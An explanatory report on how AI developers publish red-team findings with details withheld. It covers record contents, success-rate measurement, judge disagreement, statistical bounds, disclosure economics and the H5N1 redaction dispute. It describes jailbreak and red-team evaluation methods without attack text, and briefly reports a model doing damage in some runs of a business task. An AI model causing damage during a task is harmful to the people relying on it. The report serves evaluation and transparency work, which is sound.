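# Publishing AI red-team findings with details withheld: what redaction removes, and how readers can still check the result

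## What a red-team finding contains and why parts of it are withheld

Red teaming means attacking or misusing a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. The practice comes from the military and computer security, and AI developers now use it to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in their models. They publish only part of what the testers learn, because some details would help an attacker and others would expose a trade secret, a customer or a business partner.

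Most red-teaming exercises on generative AI follow four steps, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behavior, and analyze the evidence so that developers can repair the model and test its successors. Definitions differ on who counts as a red team. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often with the developer taking part. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for evaluation by third parties. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, reports that the term is also used more loosely for a group of people trying to make a model produce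 unwanted output. If a developer says only that it red-teamed a model, readers therefore can't tell whether employees or outsiders attacked it.

Red teaming also differs from benchmarking, which runs a model through a fixed set of questions. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue from their work at Microsoft, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, that benchmarks measure kinds of harm already defined, while red teams can look for unfamiliar ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which gives one good example of a failure without trying to say how often it happens. If the transcript is withheld, readers have little evidence left for an existence proof, but they can still interpret a rate if the counting rules are published.

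A finding is one result of a red-team exercise, with the record of how the testers obtained it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is a set of conditions or behavior that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy, while an incident is a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Red teams mostly find flaws, so a finding doesn't require that anyone was harmed.

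Developers usually publish these findings in a system card or a risk report. A system card accompanies a new model and summarizes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, often with a full private version and a redacted public one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, provides for a risk report every three to six months. These reports share much of their content with Anthropic's system cards but add an overall judgment of risk and an explanation of why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

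### One finding in full

The finding below is invented and harmless. An online store has an AI assistant that answers questions about deliveries. A tester tries to make the assistant reveal other people's orders, making 10 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Assistant version 2.1 on the store's public website, with a filter that screens replies for personal data |
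| Tester's access and skill | One experienced outside tester with an ordinary customer account and no view of the assistant's internal instructions |
| Instructions to the tester | Try to make the assistant show an order that belongs to someone else |
| Attack input | Full text of the 40 scenarios |
| Transcripts | All 400 conversations in order, including those in which nothing went wrong |
| Rule for judging success | The reply shows an item, address or delivery date from another customer's order; two people check every reply |
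| Attempts and result | 12 successes in 400 attempts (3%) |
| Severity | Medium: personal data of one customer at a time, no payment details |
| Result after the fix | Version 2.2, same scenarios, attempts and rule: 0 successes in 400 |

### Why each part belongs in the record

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate of harm observed in a red-team evaluation depends jointly on the model, how testers try to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. A change in any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

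A finding needs to identify the model by more than its name. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems through which people report AI flaws, and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a repair depends on knowing the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter reached it and the location, since one model may run on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The same entry should record which safeguards were on, because if the store's tester had worked with the reply filter off, the tester's 12 disclosures would describe a product that no customer uses.

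Readers can use the tester's access and skill to judge who else could do the same thing. Microsoft's red team names an "actor" in each case, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user encountering the failure by accident. A leak that any shopper can trigger from a normal account is more worrying than one that requires access to the store's servers. Skill is harder to record, but it matters most when an attack fails, because an expert might succeed where a beginner did not.

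Another tester would need the instructions, the attack input and the transcripts to repeat the work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets out a minimum record for this purpose. It includes the model's hidden instructions and generation settings, what the attacker could see or change, and every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries. Transcripts also let a reader check whether a reported success was real. For one attack method, a keyword check gave a perfect score on all 50 requests put to a model. When the researchers read the final responses, they found that 31 just returned the request instead of answering it.

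That keyword check was a rule for judging success, and the choice of rule can change a result severalfold. Testers usually summarize their work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful, and often leave the judging to software. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. They then ran eight automated judges on identical outputs. For 520 responses from one model, one judge counted 1.9% as successes, another counted 7.7%, and a human annotator counted 5.0%. The first judge's count was low largely because it missed misinformation, such as fake news, and the second's was high largely because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs. These two judges also disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable. The human labels came from one person, so they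 are only a reference point, but the spread between the judges does not depend on them.

Two publications can also use the same judge but report different success rates because they count different scores as successes. Using one judge's scores on a five-point scale, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score. The store's record includes a rule that a stranger could apply, which avoids some of this trouble. A looser rule that counted a reply merely confirming that another customer had placed an order might well have produced more than 12 successes.

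The number of attempts matters because repetition alone raises the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when *p* is 1%, this chance grows from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90. They also tested repetition on Llama 2, an older model that anyone can download. When they made each of 50 harmful requests once, their AI judge classified none of the answers as harmful. After they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, the judge had classified at least one answer as harmful for 25 of the 50 requests.

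That experiment counts requests with at least one success, while the store counts individual attempts. A record has to specify which of the two was counted. A reader who sees only "3%" cannot tell whether the store's 12 disclosures came from as few as 2 of its 40 scenarios or as many as 12.

Severity is the most openly subjective entry. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that assigns it automatically, based on the kind of harm and how fully the model complied. The platform saves the rating with the prompt, the response and a link to the whole conversation. A label such as "medium" means little without the reasoning behind it, so the store's record lists what leaked and what did not.

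The result after a fix applies to the product readers may now be using. The retest has to use the same scenarios, attempts and rule as the original test, because otherwise the drop from 12 to 0 might come from an easier test. Even then, the engineers may have fixed little beyond the 40 scripted conversations, which is why Kaur makes any safety claim conditional on good behavior extending beyond the test prompts.

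### Reasons for withholding

Hazard redaction removes details that would help someone cause harm, while confidentiality redaction protects trade secrets, customers, staff or third parties. In the store's record, the text of the 40 scenarios is a candidate for hazard redaction while version 2.1 is still running. The name of the company that supplied the underlying model would be a confidentiality matter even after the fix.

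The standard vocabulary for the first kind comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." Several of his subtypes apply to red-team reports. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable person needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public. Deleting the store's scenarios removes the data hazard, but a thief can still learn where to look from the published sentence "the assistant sometimes shows other people's orders." Bostrom also warns that concealment can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

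Bostrom's term "information hazard" is broader than hazard redaction because it also includes the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property, which this report treats as a matter of confidentiality. He catalogued these risks without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so calling a detail an information hazard does not settle whether a developer should withhold it.

Developers often have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold the same passage. A description of how the store's reply filter works, for example, would help attackers evade it and rivals copy it. The developer can choose which reason to give, and public safety is the more sympathetic one. Readers cannot tell from the redaction alone which reason motivated it.

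Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting its risk reports include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many of these justifications will be very high-level. In the first risk report that Anthropic issued under the policy's third version, readers can tell roughly where an appendix was removed because the contents page lists "[Appendix redacted]" between a section on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, the files that hold a trained model.

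Three other reasons for withholding details come up less often. The first is privacy, which is confidentiality for individuals. The store's 12 successful transcripts contain real customers' addresses, which the store should black out even if it publishes everything else. The second is classification, which applies when a government treats material as a national-security secret, so the developer doesn't get to decide whether to publish it. The third is that the law forbids sharing some outputs at all, above all sexual images of children, yet only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave reporters guidance on such outputs.

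Evaluators may also withhold harmless test questions so that they can use them again. Models learn from text gathered from the internet, so a published question can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then pass the test because it has already seen the question. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists this leakage among the causes of falsely high scores. The store has the same reason to withhold its 40 scenarios after the fix, when they no longer endanger anyone.

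### Reproducibility and independent verification

When the attack input is withheld, the result is usually no longer reproducible, meaning that others can't rerun the test from the public record and get a similar result. Independent verification may still be possible, because someone who does not depend on the party that reported the result can confirm it without the details being public.

If the store published only its count of 12 in 400, an auditor with no stake in the store could still read the transcripts, apply the rule and arrive at 12. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the result, but the count would be independently verified. Rereading the transcripts would expose a wrong count, but it might not expose a badly designed test or conversations missing from the file. Running the scenarios again on a saved copy of version 2.1 would be a stronger check. Anthropic's policy provides for outside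 reviewers who receive a private version of a risk report, with few or no redactions, and publish their comments. The company also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. These employees may well catch errors, but their agreement is not independent verification because they depend on Anthropic.

Full publication does not guarantee that anyone can repeat a result. If the store releases the entire record after version 2.2 has replaced version 2.1, a reader who follows it will probably see no leaks, but that would not disprove the original 12. Schwartz and colleagues list unstable model versions and thin descriptions of test design among the obstacles to reproducing AI evaluations. Unstable versions are the biggest problem for models that run only on a company's own servers, where the company can change or withdraw them at any time. Wan and colleagues and Nguyen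 and colleagues both used models whose weights anyone can download and keep, so later researchers can at least test the same model. Replies will still vary from run to run, and a second set of 400 attempts on version 2.1 might give 9 successes or 15. The developer of a hosted model can save the old version and let a reviewer test it, which allows a check that published details alone cannot provide.

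## How much a reader can infer when details are missing

Most readers cannot rerun a red-team exercise, so they have to decide how much a published text should change their view of a system's safety. The usual measure is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a developer would publish the text if the system were safe, divided by the probability that it would publish the same text if the system were unsafe. Readers multiply their prior odds that the system is safe by this ratio to get their new odds, so a text with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence, however long it is.

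Suppose a reader thinks a system is 80% likely to be safe, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the developer publishes a short, reassuring summary. In this invented example, developers publish such summaries for 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones, since a team can overlook a flaw or describe it mildly. A safe system is then about 1.6 times as likely as an unsafe one to get a reassuring summary, so the reader's confidence rises to about 86%. Now suppose the developer instead publishes a full report that an outsider has checked, and that such reports are reassuring for 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. A safe system is 9 times as likely to get a reassuring report, so the reader's confidence rises from 80% to about 97%.

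A reassuring full report is stronger evidence of safety than a reassuring redacted one because an unsafe system rarely receives it. Safe systems also receive reassuring full reports slightly less often, as they would if a thorough check raised a few false alarms. A redaction therefore weakens the evidence when it makes the published text easier to write about an unsafe system. Deleting a supplier's name rarely does that, but deleting the number of attempts nearly always does.

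With the same numbers, the chance that the developer publishes no summary is 5% if the system is safe and 40% if it is unsafe. A missing summary therefore lowers the reader's confidence that the system is safe from 80% to about 33%. That is a much larger change than a published summary would cause, provided the reader had good reason to expect a summary.

### What a count can support

Counts let readers calculate some of what they would otherwise have to guess. In the online store's invented record, the assistant revealed other customers' orders in 12 of 400 attempts, or 3.0%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well) is about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the store had published only "3%", it might have meant 3 in 100 attempts, with an interval of about 1.0% to 8.5%.

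When none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, a reader can rule out success rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the chance of no success in *n* attempts, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5% when the success rate *p* is about 3/*n*. The store's retest after the fix had 0 successes in 400 attempts, which bounds the rate near 0.75%, while 0 in 30 would bound it only near 10%. The sentence "we found no successful attacks" gives no bound because it omits the number of attempts. The store could truthfully publish it after only two, and an assistant that fails half the time would have a one-in-four chance of passing both.

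Kaur extends this arithmetic to likelihood ratios. Suppose a developer runs 520 test prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and sees no harmful output. That result favors a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A reader who was 80% sure of the lower rate beforehand would be about 98% sure afterward in the first case, where harm is more common, and 84% sure in the second.

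Kaur also calculates how many independent attempts, all without a failure, a developer needs for claims of different strength:

| Claim | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% | Harm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean run favors half this rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The clean run favors half this rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
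| The clean run favors half this rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to support every claim in the table at a rate of 1%, but only the weakest one at 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a run of 520 prompts will produce no failures 59% of the time. Even 100,000 attempts are too few to reach 2 to 1 if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur leaves open whether any category of harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because hardly anyone has measured the rates. If one is, the developer needs another kind of evidence.

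When a report omits the number of attempts, readers can be unable to tell even which way the evidence points. Suppose a developer reports one harmful output without the number of attempts, and a reader wants to know whether the true rate is 1% or 0.5%. One failure in 520 attempts favors the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would have produced about five, but one failure in 20 attempts favors the higher rate by 1.8 to 1. Publishing the number of attempts doesn't help an attacker, yet when Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers, only one harm rate came with exact counts of both failures and attempts.

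These bounds apply only to the kind of input the developer tested. Kaur compared the prompts in two public test sets with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is partly by design, since attackers do not write like ordinary users. Kaur also had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. But a reader who sees neither the prompts nor a description of them can't tell which population of inputs the bounds describe.

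### Attempts that share a scenario

The bound of 0.75% assumes 400 independent attempts. The store's tester made 10 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5 and the 400 attempts carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 4%. The same correction widens the interval around the original 3% to roughly 0.9–10%.

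Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into a formula for independent attempts gives only a rough guide, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own failure rate. With the same correlation, that model gives the store a bound of about 2.5%. Both figures are several times 0.75%. The correlation of 0.5 is assumed, and the store could instead estimate it from its own transcripts. A reader who sees only "0 in 400" can't make either correction, because both require the number of scenarios.

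Real failure rates can vary widely from task to task. In an exploratory test in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 20 business tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract, for a total of 224 runs. It did damage in only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. The damage rate across all runs was about 2%, but a customer who needs that one task faces a rate of about 16%. A tester who tried the task only once would have missed the damage about five times in six. The results for the other tasks are also weaker evidence of safety than they look, since several tasks had just 8 runs, and seeing no damage in 8 runs is compatible with a damage rate of up to 37%.

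When testers sample several responses to each prompt, it also matters whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur points to Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to harmful cases but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters because users receive responses.

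Trials are even harder to count when the red team is human. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial if the expert shapes each message in light of the last reply. Another trial requires a fresh start by a different person, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. A published result of "100 attacks, no successes" may therefore describe only one trial.

One trial can still be strong evidence if the team is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If this team cannot break a system, that result favors safety by 9 to 1, as much as the checked full report did. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable systems, the same result favors safety by only 1.5 to 1. To estimate the 90% figure, a developer has to test the team on a model known to have the dangerous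 ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that rate, "our experts could not do it" may reflect the experts' skill more than the system's safety.

### Choices behind a published rate

Two success rates can be reported with exact counts and still measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reexamines a study in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older method on 31%. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request, picked the one that looked most harmful, and counted the request as a success if that response passed their judge. The older method had only one chance per request, because they collected a single response.

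The paper also reports a test in which the researchers sent 160 plain requests, with no special attack, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. They got at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with an elaborate attack, though it used a different judge. A reader who saw 89% and 31% without the number of responses would conclude that the new method was almost three times as effective, but much of the gap may come from repetition.

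Withholding prompts can make a result look worse than it is, although critics of redaction usually fear the opposite. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% for political requests that it said broke OpenAI's rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reviewed the ten political prompts and judged that only one clearly asked for something the rules forbade, seven were borderline, and two broke no rule. This review was possible because the prompts were public. If the earlier team had withheld them as hazardous, readers would have seen the high rate but could not have checked whether the prompts broke the rules.

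The judge's errors also distort success rates. The measured rate equals the true success rate times the share of successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly flags as successes. In the paper's example, two systems each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. If a developer published these rates with only the judge's overall accuracy, readers would think one system was safer.

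These errors matter most at the low rates that developers tend to report. If 1% of attacks truly succeed and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the measured rate will be about 3% even if the judge misses nothing. When a test finds no successes, the risk is that the judge missed some. If the store's two checkers caught only half of the leaks, finding 0 in 400 independent attempts would put the upper bound on the true rate near 1.5% instead of 0.75%.

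Wan and colleagues found that their automated judges disagreed far more often on successful attacks than on failed ones. All eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses, nearly all of which were failed attacks. The other 112 responses included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had counted as successes. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its judges agreed on 89% of responses and still have no reliable count of successful attacks.

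The judges disagree partly because they define success differently. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal, while others require output that could plausibly cause harm. An absurd fake news story counts as a success only under the looser definition. Omitting the judge's criterion and the score at which a reply counts as a success would therefore mislead a reader. Large differences can still hold across judges; for example, all eight rated one attack method at least 58 percentage points more successful than another. A reader who doesn't know the criterion has some reason to believe a gap of that size, but not a gap of two or three points.

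The instructions given to testers also change what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways the instructions differed, including length, time limits and the expertise required. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same automated attacker used these versions against five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

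Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm than for examples and definitions, because the researchers assigned the harms. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so some other feature of those texts might explain the differences. The attacker was software, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown.

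Omitting what testers were told to attempt can make a system look safer than it is. Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named one severe example. A developer that published the 5.3% without saying that its testers had pursued a single, heavily guarded target would make the model look less vulnerable than a broader exercise would. A low rate also doesn't rule out harms that nobody asked the testers to look for.

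Feffer and colleagues call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable," which goes a little too far, since even one confirmed success shows that the attack can work. As a practical remedy, they suggest that developers describe the instructions along the 13 dimensions when the exact wording is too hazardous to publish. For the store, this might mean disclosing that one experienced tester pursued a single kind of leak, with no worked examples and a fixed number of attempts. That would tell a reader which exercises the 3% can be compared with, while revealing little that would help a thief.

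### What readers can infer from a redaction

Developers also choose which results to publish, so a reader has to interpret the gaps as well as the text. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the classic argument about such gaps. A seller offers a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie, and buyers know the seller has counted. If the seller promises "at least six apples," buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude the box is empty.

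Sellers respond by disclosing everything. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, describe this as unraveling from the top. The seller with the best news discloses it to avoid being mistaken for anyone worse. Buyers then know that a silent seller doesn't have the best news, so the seller with the next-best news discloses too, and so on. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and treats anything withheld as unfavorable, so the salesman has no reason to withhold anything.

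This argument holds only under demanding conditions. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has the information, and they can check any claim at no cost. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom notes that the conclusion depends on this and does not explore the case where the buyer can't verify it. If red-team reports met these conditions, redaction would hardly matter, because everyone would read a hidden success rate as a terrible one, and every developer with a better rate would publish it.

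Readers of a red-team report seldom know how many exercises the developer ran. Milgrom analyzes a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds that the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer allows for this by assuming that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one, but this requires knowing how many facts there were. Suppose that the store's assistant fails in 3% of independent attempts, and the store runs five exercises of 30 attempts each. The chance that at least one exercise has no failures is about 92%. If the store publishes only that exercise, a reader who applies the rule of three will get an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate that looks justified, although the store would almost always have had such an exercise to publish.

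Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firms' future earnings. One answer economists have developed from this work is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager knows anything. As Ben-Porath and colleagues explain, unraveling depends on everyone knowing that the silent party has information. If a silent manager might simply have no news, outsiders can't assume the worst, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers with none. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, compare this case with one in which outsiders know that the manager is informed but disclosure is costly. In both, the manager discloses only news that is good enough.

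Unlike with plain silence, a reader who sees a redaction knows that something is there, but can't tell whether the developer could have safely published it. Suppose that 80% of the results in a certain kind of passage are favorable, and that 30% of these passages are too hazardous to publish, whatever the result. The developer publishes every favorable result that it safely can, and cites hazard to withhold all the unfavorable ones. The chance that a redacted passage hides a favorable result is then (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2), or about 55%.

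If no excuse were acceptable, that chance would be zero, as Grossman and Milgrom predict. If 90% of the passages were truly hazardous, it would be about 78%, just below the reader's starting estimate of 80%. So the more often the excuse is true, the better it hides a developer that uses it dishonestly. Dishonest use also hurts a developer whose favorable result really is too dangerous to publish. The reader still puts the chance at 55%, because that developer's blacked-out passage looks like all the others. If a trusted reviewer confirmed only that the passage was hazardous, the reader's estimate would return to 80%. To raise it further, the reviewer would have to say something about the result.

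The freedom to withhold results can hurt whoever has it. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a manager who chooses between a project that always yields 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal chance. Outsiders cannot see which project the manager picked. If they assume it was the certain one, the manager does better by gambling, because the manager can announce a 6 and hide a 0, which outsiders will take for a 4. Outsiders anticipate this. When the manager has evidence to show no more than half the time, the only stable outcome is that the manager gambles and averages 3 instead of 4. A developer in a similar position has a selfish reason to commit, before testing begins, to a rule about which results it will publish.

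Some evidence suggests that companies use acceptable excuses to hide bad news. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has let companies redact contracts in their public filings if the hidden information is immaterial to investors and releasing it would harm the company competitively. *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?* finds that companies request more of these redactions when investors bet unusually heavily on their shares falling. The researchers take such bets as a sign that managers have bad news. The link between the bets and the requests is stronger where the risk of a lawsuit is lower.

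Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, find that after a company files a redacted contract, its share price takes longer to reflect information and its insiders trade more than after an unredacted filing. Both studies use the behavior of investors and insiders to infer what was hidden, and commercial contracts differ from red-team reports. The result most relevant to AI developers is that companies redacted more often after a 2019 rule change reduced the SEC's scrutiny of redacted contracts.

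## Ways to remove dangerous details and what each one costs

A developer can withhold a dangerous passage from the public in several ways, and some leave readers with far less evidence than others. The simplest is to delete the passage and publish the rest.

### Deleting a passage or describing it loosely

Two parts of the online store's record would help a thief: the text of the 40 scenarios, and the transcripts, which repeat that text. Deletion removes both and leaves the rest. A general description replaces exact entries with vaguer ones, so more of the record is lost. The table shows the store's finding after deletion, as a general description, and as an assurance only that testing took place.

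| Version | Published text | What readers can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack input deleted | "One experienced outside tester with an ordinary customer account tried to make version 2.1 of our assistant show someone else's order. The reply filter was on. The tester made 10 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In 12 of the 400 attempts (3%), the reply showed an item, address or delivery date from another customer's order. Two people checked every reply. Severity is medium: one customer at a time, no payment details. Version 2.2 had 0 leaks in 400 attempts with the same scenarios and rule. We are withholding the scenarios and transcripts because they would help someone repeat the attack." | Whether the 12 leaks were real; whether the scenarios were a fair test; whether someone else would get the same result |
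| 2. General description | "An outside tester found that our assistant sometimes revealed details of other customers' orders. About 3% of attempts succeeded. We have fixed the problem and retested the assistant." | All of the above, and also how uncertain the 3% is; which version and safeguards it describes; what counted as a success; whether the retest was as hard as the first test, and what it found |
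| 3. Assurance only | "Outside experts tested our assistant for privacy risks, and we have addressed the issues they raised." | All of the above, and also whether any order leaked, and how often |

A thief learns almost nothing more from version 1 than from version 2. Both disclose that the assistant could leak orders without explaining how to make it do so. But version 1 is much more useful to readers, who can calculate how far the true leak rate might be from 3%, tell whether they are using the affected version of the assistant, and compare the retest with the original test. The store could improve version 1 at little risk by adding how many of the 40 scenarios produced a leak, since readers need that number to judge how much evidence the 400 attempts provide.

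Version 3 hides the idea of the attack, which may be worth doing if nobody else has thought of it. But it is almost worthless as evidence, because a store could publish the same sentence whether or not its assistant leaks.

Publishers who withhold the attack input can usually still give the counts, the model version, the judging rule and the retest result. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful abilities, reports its public contests in roughly this way. For a contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 successful breaks of a model's safeguards. These figures would not help anyone attack a model, but readers can use them to confirm the published rate of 2.8% per attempt. Readers can also see that an attempt means one message and that only 1,179 participants achieved a break. The attempts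 are far from independent, because each participant sent more than a thousand messages on average.

The judging rule is the entry second most likely to need cuts, after the attack input. An examiner grading a model's answers about a weapon may use a checklist of correct steps, which is close to a set of instructions. The developer can withhold the steps and publish the checklist's structure, for example that a success requires 8 of 10 necessary steps. A version number can also be sensitive while other companies still run the vulnerable version, and attackers can learn from a bad retest result that the flaw is still open. These last two reasons for withholding details no longer apply once everyone has the fix.

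### The H5N1 papers

Biologists tried to publish with details deleted in 2011, but the plan failed within months. That fall, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two manuscripts about the bird flu virus H5N1, one from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin. Both groups had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. The board advised the groups to publish their conclusions without the data needed to repeat the experiments. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this recommendation unprecedented.

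If the mutations had been deleted, readers could still have learned that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which scientists had not been sure of. But the mutations were the most dangerous detail and potentially the most useful one for preventing a pandemic, because health officials who monitor the virus in birds might need to know them.

In March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The authors had presented further unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February before revising their papers, and the majority concluded that the new versions would not enable misuse in the near term.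 It also thought that knowing specific mutations might improve surveillance, and feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information they needed, which could damage cooperation against pandemics.

The six dissenters judged the same Fouchier manuscript to be "immediately and directly enabling." They also doubted that surveillance programs could make quick use of the mutations, because the virus might evolve differently in nature. Even 18 advisers who had read the full text and questioned the authors disagreed about how dangerous it was. When readers learn only that experts approved or rejected a redaction, those experts may have been similarly divided.

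Redaction also faced a practical obstacle. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), some of whom had served on the board, write in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* that the board learned after several months that redaction was not feasible. Export rules were one of several factors that required the researchers to publish either all of their methods and results or none. The board's own findings mention legal difficulties only in passing, so it is hard to tell how much those difficulties influenced the vote.

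Both papers were published in 2012 with their genetic data included. The reversal is weak evidence against deleting details in general, because new data had changed the majority's estimate of the danger and nobody had a working way to give the deleted details to the people who needed them. Both the majority and the dissenters called for one.

Deletion protects only what other people can't find out for themselves, so its protection would have been limited even if the law had allowed it. The board noted that both groups had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably consider similar experiments. By the end of 2013, Casadevall and colleagues could point to at least two more papers on laboratory-made mutations in bird flu viruses. An attack on an AI model is often much easier to rediscover than a virus experiment, since anyone with an account can try.

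### Totals, stand-in tasks and samples

A developer can run the complete test but publish only summary figures, such as sums or rates. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past each one's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A price shows roughly who could afford an attack without disclosing how to carry it out. To interpret "held," however, readers need to know how much the testers spent before they stopped.

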